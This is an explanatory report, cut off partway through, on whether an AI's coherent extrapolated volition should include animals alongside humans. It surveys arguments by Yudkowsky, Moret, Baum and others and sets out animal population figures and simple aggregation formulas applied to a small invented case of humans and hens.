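# Aggregating the interests of humans and animals in an AI's extrapolated collective preference

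## The problem of forming one preference from few humans and many animals

Under some proposals, a very capable artificial intelligence (AI) would act on the combined wishes of a whole population, after correcting those wishes for ignorance and hasty thinking. In the best known proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the population is humankind. Animals far outnumber humans, and many are probably sentient, meaning that they have experiences that feel good or bad to them. Including animals in the population raises the questions of whether an AI could still form one preference from everyone's and whose wishes it would mostly reflect. The answers depend on who belongs to the population, what it means for a hen or a fish to want something, how a hen's gain compares with a human's, and which rule is used to combine their wishes.

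### What one person would want, and what a group would

A being's extrapolated volition is what it would want if it knew more, reasoned better and understood itself better. Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the right goals), gives a simple example in its article *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*. A friend asks for orange juice, but the refrigerator has none. It does have lemonade, so the helper brings that, guessing that the friend would have asked for it had they known what was there. The helper extrapolates the friend's volition by adding one fact to a model of the friend's mind and working out what the friend would then request.

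The lemonade case adds only a fact, while Arbital's other examples add arguments and self-knowledge. Someone bent on revenge against a rival family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to a civilization. Someone who campaigns to outlaw green shoes, supposedly out of kindness, might stop after seeing a good deal of bitterness in a printout of their emotions.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who devised CEV, distinguishes a person's volition from their decision. He imagines Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition is box B, where the diamond is. This extrapolation covers what Yudkowsky calls a short "distance", because Fred would agree with it as soon as somebody explained. At a long distance, the present-day Fred would find his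 extrapolated volition incomprehensible and could no longer confirm that anyone had got it right. Yudkowsky also describes how "spread" and "muddle" can make a volition hard to read. Spread is unpredictability in what the person would come to want. Muddle is self-contradiction, as in someone who would refuse a banana if offered one and complain if not.

A helper serving a group also has to deal with conflict. In Arbital's version, two people want juice and the helper can carry only one kind. It looks for a juice that both like. If there is none, it finds one that the first person likes and the second is lukewarm about, perhaps tossing a coin to decide who gets their way. When a whole population has no common wish, as with pizza toppings, Arbital advises that the AI leave the matter alone and act only on what nearly everyone would want, such as not being turned into paperclips.

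### The 2004 definition

Yudkowsky describes humankind's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), in what he calls poetic terms, as what people would wish if they had more knowledge and quicker minds, were closer to the kind of people they would like to be, and had "grown up farther together". The AI is meant to act where these extrapolations converge and people's wishes reinforce each other. People's wishes about how to extrapolate and how to interpret the result also count.

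If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but sincerely believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition, because the person Fred wishes to be would repudiate it. "Grown up farther together" means that the AI models people influencing each other rather than extrapolating each person in isolation. The definition's last clauses let people exclude desires they would not want the AI to consider, and let the procedure rewrite or replace itself.

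Yudkowsky treats coherence as a matter of degree, not a majority vote. A weak, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, unmuddled preference of 10%. Coherence rises as more people agree and as they hold the wish with stronger emotion or a more settled philosophy. It falls as more people actively disagree, though muddled opposition lowers it less. Yudkowsky also requires less coherence for the AI to prevent something than to bring it about. If far-future versions of humanity would probably attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive today can understand, the AI should perhaps stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but it should not fill people's lives with cheesecake.

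Both numbers and strength therefore count, and Yudkowsky gives no formula for weighing one against the other. The lack of a formula may be tolerable among humans, since people are roughly alike and can often tell how much something matters to someone else. With a few humans on one side and a great many animals on the other, the relative weight given to numbers and strength could determine the outcome.

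The extrapolation base is the set of beings whose volitions the AI extrapolates and combines. Yudkowsky described this set as "humankind", and Arbital later restated it as currently existing humans. Arbital presents coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as a target for builders who already trust themselves to give an AI very complicated goals, and advises against it for a first system.

### Three decisions that come before the AI's answer

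CEV is a form of what economists and political scientists call social choice, a procedure that derives a group decision from individual views. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum 2020) divides the design of any such procedure into three decisions: standing (whose values count), measurement (how the AI finds out what those values are), and aggregation (how it combines them). The paper discusses animals under all three.

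He discusses standing using the example of robots that manage livestock. Robots that learn their values from humans alone could continue the present treatment of farm animals, or worsen it if the callousness of management replaced the empathy of farmhands. Robots that also learned from the livestock might treat the animals better, though this could reduce the supply of meat and milk. In the extreme case, they might conclude that the animals should go free.

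Preferences are hard to measure even in people. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses, in which the rates ranged from minus 6% to infinity, partly because the studies used different methods. Preferences are harder to measure in cows and frogs, which cannot answer questions. Researchers can watch their behavior or scan their brains, but must then interpret the results without knowing what it is like to be a cow or a frog.

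Baum doubts that "one individual, one vote" makes sense if the voters include organisms such as bacteria. Designers could give animals a smaller vote on the grounds that humans are more cognitively sophisticated, but he points out that the same argument would give humans a smaller vote than any more sophisticated being with standing.

Baum argues that designers cannot leave the questions of standing, measurement and aggregation to the AI, even though it will be cleverer than they are. A procedure for deciding who counts must already specify whom to consult, how to read their views and how to combine them, so its conclusions on all three questions depend on earlier answers to them. Baum's example is women's right to vote, which came about in the United States and elsewhere when men voted for it.

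Yudkowsky's definition contains a partial reply, since it allows the procedure to rewrite itself. An AI that began by consulting only humans could end up consulting hens too, if the extrapolated humans wanted that. But humans would have made that choice without the hens, which is Baum's point. How much this matters in practice depends on whether different starting lists would lead to the same answer. If every reasonable list did, the designers' choice would do no harm. Baum accepts that aggregation stops mattering where everyone agrees, but adds that nobody can assume such agreement in advance.

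### Preferences, interests and welfare

Aggregation also requires a definition of what is being combined. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, distinguishes several targets that people confuse when they talk of aligning an AI with "values", including the preferences a person's behavior reveals, the preferences the person would have if rational and informed, and what is objectively in the person's interest. An AI could follow any one of these and violate the others.

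A dog with a bar of chocolate makes the difference plain. The dog has a preference for eating the chocolate: it wants to. It has an interest in not eating it, because chocolate poisons dogs, whatever the dog wants. Its welfare is how well its life is going for the dog itself, taken as a whole, and a bout of poisoning would lower it. (Gabriel treats interest and well-being as a single target. Keeping them apart is useful here, because an interest is a particular thing that is good or bad for a being, while welfare is a level that one can try to put a number on.)

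Revealed preferences are a poor guide even for humans. Gabriel notes that many different sets of goals fit the same behavior, and that people who have had little often learn to want little. An animal that has known only a cage may well have learned to want little too.

Extrapolated volition is close to Gabriel's informed preference, so CEV combines what beings would want, whereas comparisons between species usually use welfare. Using those comparisons in CEV requires assuming that an animal, if it knew more and reasoned better, would want whatever makes its own life go best. That assumption is often false for humans, who also want things for their children, for strangers, for the time after their death and, in some cases, for animals such as hens.

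This last kind of wish lets animals' interests influence the result in a second way. Under direct inclusion, animals are in the extrapolation base, as in the philosopher Adrià Moret's proposal to extrapolate the preferences of all sentient beings. Under indirect inclusion, only humans are in the base, and animals count to the extent that extrapolated humans care about them. According to Arbital, indirect inclusion should protect animals quite well, because few people would gain much from hurting animals in a world with a superintelligence, so a small minority that strongly objected should be able to prevent it.

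### How many there are

The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) puts the human population at 8.2 billion in July 2026. Animal counts are less reliable for the more numerous groups. Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory farmed* estimates that about 23 billion land animals are on factory farms at any one time. This is 74% of all land livestock, which implies a total of about 31 billion. Rethink Priorities has estimated how many farmed fish, shrimps and insects are alive at once, but its insect estimate covers only black soldier flies and mealworms. For wild fish, the high estimate in Reducing Suffering's *How many wild animals are there* is a hundred times the low one, and the page describes its figures as amateur estimates.

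The best evidence on small land animals comes from Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023), who combined measurements from about 500 sites in *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*. Their total of 10<sup>19</sup> soil arthropods is often mistaken for a count of insects, but over 95% of these animals are mites and springtails, which are not insects. That leaves at most about 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> insects in the soil on the central estimate.

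| Group | Alive at one time | Per human | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmed land animals | about 31 billion | 4 | Our World in Data |
| Farmed finfish | 223 billion (180 to 265 billion) | 27 | Rethink Priorities |
| Farmed shrimps | 230 billion (150 to 370 billion) | 28 | Rethink Priorities |
| Farmed insects (two kinds) | 38 billion (4 to 255 billion) | 5 | Rethink Priorities |
| Wild fish | 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> or more | 1,200 to 120,000 | Reducing Suffering |
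| Ants, excluding those in trees | 5 × 10<sup>16</sup> (1 to 9 × 10<sup>16</sup>) | 6 million | Rosenberg and colleagues |
| All soil arthropods | 10<sup>19</sup> (0.5 to 2 × 10<sup>19</sup>) | 1.2 billion | Rosenberg and colleagues |

Even the number of chickens is uncertain. Rethink Priorities estimates that 10.1 billion broilers, or chickens raised for meat, are alive at once. A reader's comment under the forum post *Forecasting farmed animal numbers in 2033* cites United Nations food statistics that imply nearly twice as many broilers, along with 8.44 billion laying hens, about one per human.

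The more familiar figures count deaths per year. Farms sent 87.9 billion land animals to slaughter in 2024, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026). *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually* (Mood, Lara and colleagues, 2023) puts the number of farmed fish killed in 2019 at 124 billion, with a range of 78 to 171 billion. The ratio of fish to broilers depends heavily on whether one counts yearly deaths or living animals, because broilers live for weeks and many farmed fish for more than a year. By Rethink Priorities' figures, farms kill fewer than two finfish per broiler but hold 22 per broiler at any given moment. CEV refers to beings that currently exist, so the count of living animals is the relevant one here. A designer who gave standing to everyone alive at some point during the year would have a different electorate.

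### A small case with fixed numbers

Numbers this large make it hard to see which step of the procedure produces which result, so this report uses a much smaller invented case from here on. The AI must choose between option F, which is better for 10 humans, and option A, which is better for 1,000 hens. Each figure is one individual's welfare, on a scale where 0 is neutral and 1 is the best possible for its species.

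| | Each of 10 humans | Each of 1,000 hens |
|---|---|---|
| Option F | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Option A | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Suppose each individual would want the option that is better for itself. Option A then wins a headcount by 1,000 to 10. If the base includes only the humans, and none of them cares about hens, option F wins by 10 to 0.

A headcount does not measure how much anyone gains. Under option A, each human would lose 0.5 and each hen would gain 0.1, but these are fractions of two different scales, and nothing so far establishes how much a hen's scale is worth relative to a human's. The ratio of 100 animals per human is higher than the ratio for farmed animals, which is about 64 per human across the groups listed above, and far lower than the ratio for wild fish.

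### Why population ethics enters

The same 1,010 individuals exist under both options, but real choices about animals usually change which animals exist or how many. An AI that improved hens' lives by giving each one more room might leave farmers with fewer hens, and one that replaced eggs with something else would leave hardly any. Rethink Priorities' central forecast is that the number of farmed black soldier flies and mealworms alive at any one time will rise from 38 billion to 417 billion by 2033, though the range is very wide and depends largely on which insect-farming businesses succeed. An AI with influence over the economy would help decide whether those insects ever exist.

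Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes with different individuals or different numbers of them. Its questions include whether a world with fewer but happier hens is better than one with more hens, and whether adding a good life makes the world better. Simple answers soon lead to problems. For example, adding up welfare leads to the "repugnant conclusion" that enough lives barely worth living can outweigh a smaller number of excellent ones.

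Baum uses posthumans, the technologically enhanced successors that humans might one day become, to illustrate a further difficulty for a procedure built on volitions. Present-day humans may prefer to stay as they are, and if only they have standing, posthumans may never exist. If posthumans also have standing, the AI has to weigh their wish to come into existence against the humans' wish to remain human, but whether posthumans ever exist to hold that wish depends on what the AI decides.

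## Whose preferences are extrapolated: humans only or every sentient being

The choice of extrapolation base can determine the outcome before anyone compares a hen's welfare with a human's. In the worked case, humans who care nothing for hens choose option F, but giving the hens a vote changes the result to option A. Yudkowsky would start with humans alone and let them decide whether to include anyone else. Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* (2023), argues for starting with every being that might be sentient.

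### Yudkowsky's reasons for starting with humans

Yudkowsky wanted the first version of CEV to contain as few of the programmers' own moral decisions as possible, because he expected some of those decisions to be wrong. He reckoned that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong. His 2004 paper therefore has the programmers begin with living humans. The extrapolated majority can then decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees when the procedure next rewrites itself.

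On Arbital, Yudkowsky argues against including all mammals in the extrapolation base from the start, because people who favor doing so could be wrong about how much mammals matter. If nearly everyone would still favor including mammals after learning more and thinking longer, the extrapolated humans will include them. But if people would change their minds, including mammals at the outset could make a mistake permanent.

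Yudkowsky also distinguishes caring about animals from including their preferences in the extrapolation. Someone may want a pig to have a good life without wanting to live under whatever an extrapolated pig would choose. He imagines animals outvoting humans and choosing a world in which they rule as god-emperors over other animals that suffer.

Yudkowsky's remaining reply concerns fairness between humans. Suppose Beth wants the AI to protect animals and Alice does not care about them. Each has a share of influence over the future, and Beth may use as much of hers on animals as she likes. If the programmers include animals in the extrapolation base, Beth gets what she wants without using her own share, while Alice's share shrinks. Yudkowsky sees no reason for the programmers to do Beth this favor, and he fears that people would fight over control of the AI if they thought its programmers might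 grant such favors.

Yudkowsky concedes that the worries about error and strange preferences would also justify a much smaller base. The people who pay for and build the AI could argue that they might be wrong to include everyone, that their own extrapolated volitions could always add everyone later, and that the volitions of strangers might contain "some spectacular horror". Only the argument from fairness supports extending the base beyond the builders to all humans but not to animals, so the human-only boundary depends on it.

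That argument depends on who takes part in the agreement. Yudkowsky regards "everyone alive gets a say" as a Schelling point, a solution that people can settle on without negotiating because it stands out from the alternatives. Animals are not parties to this agreement, since other mammals do not sponsor the project, give it permission, or get angry at people who seem to be taking over the world.

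He treats the dead in the same way. Their volitions would be less alien than those of any other candidates, and some of them, such as the mathematician I. J. Good, contributed to the work. But dead people such as the physicist Leo Szilard cannot object to being excluded, and a supermajority of the living could still add them. Intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe are not here to withdraw their support either, and Yudkowsky thinks that many may have volitions as alien as an ichneumon wasp's.

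Starting with only humans keeps a choice open, because humans could later admit animals, whereas animals that held most of the votes might never agree to leave. But the same argument would support starting with a lone dictator, who could also admit everyone else later, and few people would accept it in that case.

### Moret's comparison with a chief executive

Moret calls his alternative Sentientist CEV. Its goal is to fulfill what all present and future sentient beings would agree they want if they had much longer to think, in better conditions. The AI would model each animal's mind and extrapolate from the model, without changing the animal. Moret reasons that if an AI can do this for human minds, it can probably do it for simpler ones.

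His main argument begins with two proposals that almost nobody would accept: that the AI extrapolate only the preferences of the chief executive of the company that builds it, or only those of men. After ideal reflection, the executive might care about everyone else's interests as much as his own, and men might care equally about women's, but if they didn't, the people left out would suffer. Animals face the same risk under a human-only CEV, since their interests count only as far as extrapolated humans care about them.

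Yudkowsky also rejects the executive's proposal, but mainly because it would be unfair to the people who share the world with the executive and would give them a motive to fight. Moret rejects it because it endangers everyone left out. Moret's objection extends to any being that can suffer, while Yudkowsky's may apply only to humans. Someone who thinks that animal suffering does not matter can reject Moret's extension of the objection to animals, because Moret assumes that it matters and argues only about what follows for the design of an AI.

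Moret also argues against the view that animals need no place in the base because humans will look after them. Who belongs in the base is worth debating only if membership changes what the AI does. If it does, the AI cannot be expected to treat animals as well outside the base as it would if they were inside. Yudkowsky could accept this and reply that animals should get only the protection humans would choose to give them.

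Moret thinks that animals have more to fear from exclusion than women would under the men-only proposal. People tend to care most about those who are close and similar to them, and animals are more distant than any human. Factory farming is another reason for concern. Moret asks the reader to imagine a world in which men had confined everyone else, made them suffer throughout their lives and killed nearly all of them before adulthood. People in that world would have more reason to fear a men-only CEV than people in ours. Present conduct is some evidence of what people would want after extrapolation, though imperfect, because extrapolation ought to remove choices made out of ignorance or habit.

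Yudkowsky described a similar danger himself. He imagined that 80% of humanity turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation. They might pass a rule letting anyone with enough computing power create innocent sentient beings and torture them, since only the 20% who cared about fairness would have a reason to oppose it. He called this "a real possibility" under CEV as he then understood it.

Arbital later added a safeguard for such cases. The AI would also extrapolate the people who contributed to the project, who could reject the result for all humanity. If they did, the AI would rerun the procedure without the parts of people's extrapolated minds that would show no concern for others if they had unchecked power. Humans would still decide whether "others" includes hens, because the contributors are all human too.

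### The argument from astronomical suffering

Moret's other main argument concerns risks of astronomical suffering, or s-risks, meaning risks of suffering on a scale far beyond everything that has happened on Earth so far. The argument is that there is some real chance that extrapolated humans would largely disregard other sentient beings, and that a civilization with a superintelligence would probably want to settle space and run very large simulations. Any beings it disregarded could then suffer in enormous numbers.

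Moret describes several ways this could happen. People who love nature might stock other planets with wildlife, and he thinks it plausible that suffering predominates in most wild animals' lives. A badly cleaned spacecraft might carry microbes to another planet, where they could eventually evolve into sentient animals. Researchers might simulate whole ecosystems, including the animals' pain. A superintelligence might create sentient programs to do parts of its work and never notice that they could suffer.

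*Animal welfare concerns are dominated by post-ASI futures* describes a smaller-scale risk under a superintelligence that does follow humanity's extrapolated volition. Some people might still want to keep parts of the Earth in a natural state, or to live a pastoral life among real, unmodified animals. An AI that let them do so would also let some animals suffer.

Moret gives reasons why non-humans are more likely to be victims than humans outside the base would be. Digital minds may take few resources to copy. Wild animals keep reproducing without anyone's help, while humans in constant agony would stop having children or try to seize control of whatever was hurting them. Insects and programs may also be unable to say that something hurts, as a human can.

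Under direct inclusion, the wishes of suffering beings would count as soon as the beings existed. Moret expects the wish to escape agony to be among the strongest any being can have, and an astronomical number of beings would share it. He concludes that it would be almost impossible for the AI to cause or allow astronomical suffering.

This conclusion depends on the AI recognizing its victims as sentient. If nobody detects a program's suffering, its preferences will be left out even under a rule that includes every sentient being. The argument also relies on a small chance of enormous harm, and Moret doesn't estimate that chance. Including quadrillions of beings whose extrapolated preferences nobody can predict also carries a small chance of disaster. Moret judges this second chance much smaller, because the preferences of the victims of any violent wish would count too.

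### The claim of everyone affected

Sentientist CEV looks undemocratic because most people would probably vote against giving animals equal consideration in an AI's goals. Moret replies with the all-affected-interests principle from democratic theory, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects has a claim to be represented in making it. A superintelligence would affect hens, so hens have such a claim. A referendum among humans cannot settle whether they do, because limiting the vote to humans already assumes that they do not. Baum gives the parallel example of men voting on whether women should vote.

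The principle gives hens a claim to representation but leaves open what form it should take. Parents and courts represent a baby's interests without asking what the baby would want if it were cleverer. A trustee could likewise represent hens using evidence about their welfare, without extrapolating their volitions. Human voters who like hens are a weaker substitute for a trustee, since nothing obliges them to put the hens' interests before their own.

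Moret also rejects the argument that only humans should be included because that is simpler than including every sentient being. Extrapolating a single person's preferences would be simpler still, and nobody thinks that makes it better. However, Yudkowsky values simplicity because it can help people agree.

### How small a chance of sentience is enough?

Nobody can be certain which beings are sentient, so Moret would include every being with a non-negligible chance of sentience, on the grounds that some chance of harming a being is worse than none. This is easy to accept for hens, since there is wide agreement that vertebrates are sentient. He thinks the evidence is also strong for many invertebrates.

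Smaller animals can be so numerous that, even if each is unlikely to be sentient, the expected number of sentient ones matches the number of humans. If a group has *N* members and each has a chance *p* of being sentient, the expected number of sentient members is *pN*. This equals the number of humans, *H*, when *p* = *H*/*N*. In the worked case, with 10 humans and 1,000 hens, that chance is 1%. For the world's ants, which outnumber humans by a few million to one, it is one in a few million, and for all soil arthropods it is about one in 1.2 billion.

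Moret sets no figure for "non-negligible", and the choice of figure could change the electorate abruptly. Suppose a designer thinks that springtails and soil mites have a one in 10,000 chance of being sentient. A cutoff of one in 1,000 would exclude them, while a cutoff of one in 100,000 would add about 10<sup>19</sup> animals to the electorate. Moret's reasoning doesn't help a designer choose between the two, because any chance of harm, however small, is worse than none.

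His premise also holds only if other things are equal, and in an extrapolation base they are not, because each new member dilutes the influence of those already there. A designer who includes springtails as a precaution may therefore give too little weight to hens, which are far more likely to be sentient.

Designers could instead weight each being's interests by its chance of being sentient, so that a small change in the estimate would change the weight only slightly. But if ants had a one in 1,000 chance of being sentient, and designers treated all interests as equally strong, ants would still have thousands of times as much weight as humanity because there are so many of them. Weighting by probability can also mislead, because the chances are not independent. If one worker ant feels nothing, the others of its species probably feel nothing either. In this example, designers would run a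 999 in 1,000 risk of giving most of the weight to beings that want nothing.

Microbes are the extreme case. A bacterium can swim toward food and away from poison, but a being can respond to its surroundings without feeling anything, as a plant presumably does when its roots grow toward water. Bacteria have no nerve cells, and there is little reason to think they feel anything. Animals such as the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, fall between microbes and insects.

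Few people would put the chance that bacteria are sentient at exactly zero, so Moret's rule works only if some chances are small enough to ignore. A one in a billion chance seems negligible for a single microbe, but it may not be for a large enough group. Designers who judge each being separately need to explain why the size of the group doesn't matter, while those who judge the group as a whole would have to include almost any sufficiently numerous form of life.

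### Infants and uncontacted peoples

Yudkowsky excludes animals because they take no part in the agreement over AI. But he includes newborn babies and people in uncontacted tribes who have never heard of AI, and they take no part in it either. He also includes any cryonics patients whom future medicine could revive.

He gives several reasons on Arbital. Ignoring powerless people who are alive seems to him much more like being a jerk than ignoring the dead does. Those people will also be present in the future that the AI shapes, their relatives might take offense if the programmers left them out, and including every living human keeps the boundary simple.

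The first two grounds also apply to many animals. A young elephant is alive and powerless, and may well still be alive when the AI begins to act. Moret therefore argues that excluding animals is unfair in the same way as excluding powerless humans. He adds that excluding powerless humans seems outrageous today partly because of past moral progress. People making the same decision in an earlier century might have felt comfortable excluding many of them, and it would have been better to consider the moral reasons than to rely on what felt acceptable.

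The risk of angering relatives does not neatly separate humans from animals either. Some dog owners would be furious if their dogs were excluded, while an uncontacted tribe has no relatives among the people building AI. Simplicity does favor including only humans, because anyone can apply the rule "every living human" without a theory of consciousness. Applying "every sentient being" requires deciding whether animals such as springtails are sentient.

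Infants also show that a being can belong to the base without having considered wishes. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2004 that a six-month-old's mind does not contain the aim of becoming an adult human, which comes from genes and parents. An AI that extrapolated an infant without considering anyone else's volition might turn it into an immensely capable mind that was still infantile. Yudkowsky wanted other people's volitions to influence the infant's development to some extent, and he raised the same concern about people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease.

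An infant therefore has a place in the base and adults to look out for it. A defender of the human-only view might say that most infants will one day be able to join the agreement themselves, but this does not cover people with severe lifelong cognitive disabilities, whom few defenders of CEV would want to leave out.

### Power and coordination as grounds for the boundary

Another defense of the human-only base is that it should include only those whose cooperation the builders need, even if other beings matter just as much. Each person would ideally like the AI to follow their own values alone, including whatever concern they have for other people and for animals. Nobody else would accept that, but rivals might agree to equal shares for all living humans as a compromise. Hens are left out because they can neither threaten the project nor offer it anything in a bargain.

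This defense explains the inclusion of uncontacted tribes better than the worry about being a jerk does. If the builders exclude one weak group, other weak groups will wonder whether they are next. Including all living humans requires little compromise, because humans want broadly similar things. Once the builders go beyond living humans, each faction may demand its own additions, such as ancestors, rivers or future generations, and somebody less scrupulous may finish an AI while they argue.

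Yudkowsky reaches a similar boundary with a thought experiment. He asks what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and sincerely wanted not to ruin the future, and then follows that advice himself. They could not persuade him to extrapolate only Muslims, and he could not persuade them to extrapolate only people like him, so each would advise the other to include the whole world. He also proposes deleting an adviser's own name from any advice about who should rule. Hens cannot give advice, so the thought experiment leaves them out. But if fairness forbids advisers from singling out themselves, it is not obvious why they may single out their own species.

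A commenter on the Arbital page argues that if the aim is to avoid conflict, it is more natural to give each person just enough influence to keep them from defecting than to give everyone equal shares. Equal shares would greatly reduce the influence of researchers, investors and regulators, the people best placed to cause trouble. The commenter lists rival schemes, including one that gives equal weight to every creature an AI could plausibly extrapolate, and doubts that any of them stands out enough to settle the question.

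The same reasoning would let a group of powerful states exclude the rest of humanity if they could do so safely. Most people would call that unjust even if it worked. The builders' need for allies can explain why they may have to settle for a human-only base, but it does not answer Moret's question of whether animals have lost something they were owed.

### Whether any boundary is neutral

In *CEV*, Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, objects to every boundary of this kind. He asks why the extrapolation base should contain only humans, and not animals, the dead, people who might have been born, or even minds that want nothing except paperclips. He argues that designers who draw a line anywhere have already put their own values into the result. The population inside the line is also partly an accident. For example, there are many Catholics because their church discourages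 birth control, and there are no dinosaurs because an asteroid hit the Earth.

This counts against Moret as much as Yudkowsky, since Moret selects sentience for moral reasons. But it does not show that all boundaries are equally bad. A reader who replied to Tomasik argued that choosing humans still rules out a great many possible outcomes, most of them terrible. The reader also warned that if builders may exclude people whose values they dislike, everyone has a reason to launch an AI first.

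Tomasik at first wanted the AI to extrapolate his own values. He did not want it to consult people who would spread life through the universe regardless of the suffering, or who would protect nature from all interference. He also expected that any army or corporation able to build such an AI would ignore CEV, and thought it more useful to persuade its future developers to care about wild animals. By 2013–2014 he had become more sympathetic to the spirit of CEV and to compromise between value systems. He wrote that cooperation means giving up part of what you want to avoid ending up with nothing. He still worried about what CEV might conclude.

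*Moral Alignment* describes a change of mind in the other direction. Its author had assumed that an AI aligned with human flourishing would necessarily be aligned with the flourishing of all life. Now that superintelligence is much closer, the author worries that such an AI might ignore factory-farmed animals and the suffering of shrimp, and wants developers to align AI with non-human life directly.

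### Moret's doubts about his own proposal

Moret calls his reasons for Sentientist CEV *pro tanto*, meaning that they count in its favor but other reasons may outweigh them. He does not conclude that developers should try to build it. One reason against trying is that an attempt might almost succeed. An AI that had learned to value digital minds would have more reason to create them than an AI that did not value them, and it might create vast numbers while failing to detect that many were suffering.

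A worse accident would be an error that reversed the AI's goal, so that it pursued the opposite of what every sentient being wants. The same error in a human-only CEV would be dreadful for humans, but the AI would not also be aiming to make every other sentient being miserable.

Moret's other doubt is that a campaign to include animals could provoke a political backlash, since some of the people with power over the AI may strongly prefer a human-only base. The backlash could leave animals worse off than if nobody had tried. Suppose the 10 humans in the worked case would block any AI that gave the hens a vote. Insisting on the vote would then gain the hens nothing, and they might do better under a human-only base, provided that at least some of the 10 humans would use their influence on the hens' behalf.

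## How much weight animals receive if only humans are counted

If only humans are in the extrapolation base, animals influence the result through the people who care about them. Hens would do well if many people wanted them to, or if a few people wanted it badly enough. Psychologists have measured how people weigh animals against humans today, but CEV would be based on what people would want after learning more and thinking longer.

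### Turning people's concern into a weight for hens

Suppose a person wants only two things, a good life for themselves and good lives for hens. Their utility, a number that is higher the more they want an outcome, is

*U* = *h* + *c* × *A*

Here *h* is the person's own welfare, and *A* is the sum of the hens' welfare, each measured on that hen's own scale. The coefficient *c* measures how much the person cares about hens. Someone with a *c* of 0.01 would give up a hundredth of their own welfare scale to lift one hen from a neutral life to the best life a hen can have.

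If the AI adds up everyone's utility, it counts each human's welfare once and the hens' welfare once for every person who cares about them, in proportion to that person's concern. The hens' weight in the total is therefore the sum of the coefficients:

*C* = *c*<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub> + … + *c*<sub>10</sub>

In the worked case, the hens' welfare adds up to 300 under option F and 400 under option A. Each human loses 0.5 under A, but a human who cares about hens also gains 100 × *c*, so that person prefers A if *c* is above 0.005. The ten humans together lose 5, so A has the higher total if *C* is above 0.05. This could happen with ten people whose *c* is slightly above 0.005, or with one person whose *c* is slightly above 0.05 and nine who don't care about hens at all.

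So far, the humans in the example don't care about each other. If they do, human losses also count more than once. In the extreme case, each of the ten cares about the other nine as much as about themselves. Each then loses 5 under option A instead of 0.5, and the thresholds are ten times as high.

| How many of the 10 care about hens | *c* each needs if humans care only about themselves and hens | *c* each needs if humans also care fully about each other |
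|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

Adding up concern in this way has the odd consequence that the hens' weight depends on how many people care about them. If ten more such people joined the population, the hens' weight would double, even though nothing about the hens had changed. Even very faint concern adds up across a large population. If each of the 8.2 billion people alive had a coefficient of one in a billion, *C* would be 8.2, and one hen would have more weight than eight farmers whom nobody else cared about. A designer could prevent this by counting only what people want for their own lives, but then hens would have no weight.

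The coefficients also need not match what animals can feel. Animals people find lovable would get more weight than equally sensitive animals people find dull or disgusting.

### Whether a few determined people are enough

On Arbital, Yudkowsky argues that animal-rights activists would not need to seize control of CEV, because even a small minority that strongly objected to hurting animals could prevent that harm.

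He gives no formula, but the sum above supplies one if people's concern for each other is left aside. Let *g* be the average cost per person of protecting the animals, *s* the share of people who care about them, and *k* the value that each of those people places on the animals' gain, measured on their own welfare scale. Protection wins if *s* × *k* is greater than *g*, or equivalently if

*k* > *g* / *s*

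Suppose one of the ten humans cares about hens. Each human would lose 0.5, so *k* must be above 5, meaning this person must care about the hens' gain ten times as much as about their own loss. But a superintelligence might find other ways to give humans nearly everything they get from option F. If each human lost only 0.01, *k* would need to be above just 0.1.

The formula doesn't depend on population size, so it also applies to humanity as a whole. If 1% of people care and protection makes everyone worse off by 0.01, each person in that 1% must care slightly more about the animals than about raising their own life from neutral to the best possible. Some committed activists may well care that much. If protection made everyone worse off by 0.5, they would have to care 50 times as much.

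Yudkowsky's claim is therefore plausible if the cost of protecting animals becomes very low, and much less so if it doesn't. It also requires letting one person's wishes count for far more than another's. If the designers capped *k* at 1 for everybody, the lone protector in the worked case could win only when the cost was below 0.1. However, Yudkowsky would have the AI require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, which helps people who object to harm.

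Yudkowsky's selfish majority is a counterexample. In Arbital's version, 90% of people would enjoy being "God-Emperors" over artificial people so much that their gains would outweigh even a strong minority's objection. Hens under a human-only CEV are in the same position as the artificial people, because they have no say either.

In the worked case, this would make some coefficients negative. If nine humans each had a *c* of −0.01 because they took some pleasure in the hens' misery, the tenth would need a *c* above 0.14 instead of 0.05. A few people's strong wishes can also work against animals. In 2023, Yudkowsky added a note, crediting Thomas Cederborg, that under one way of setting up the bargaining, a tiny group that wanted others to suffer could dictate the outcome.

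Few people are that cruel, but some could lose a lot for other reasons if animals were protected. A rancher or a hunter may want to raise or hunt real animals and reject any substitute. For such people, *g* stays high no matter what a superintelligence can make.

A reader who replied to Tomasik was more hopeful, arguing that people who want others tortured want it much less than the victims want to avoid it. This helps humans but not hens, because only humans' wish to avoid torture is counted. The reader also argued, in hens' favor, that people may care about animals more than their shopping suggests, because meat is convenient and the farms are out of sight. The same public that buys the meat also supports laws against cruelty.

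### What people choose today

The most direct evidence on how people trade animals against humans comes from *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* (Wilks, Caviola and colleagues, 2021). Participants imagined two sinking boats whose passengers could not swim. One boat carried humans and the other dogs or pigs, in numbers from one to 100. Participants could save one boat or answer that they couldn't decide. The analysis covered 207 children aged 5 to 9 and 222 American adults recruited online.

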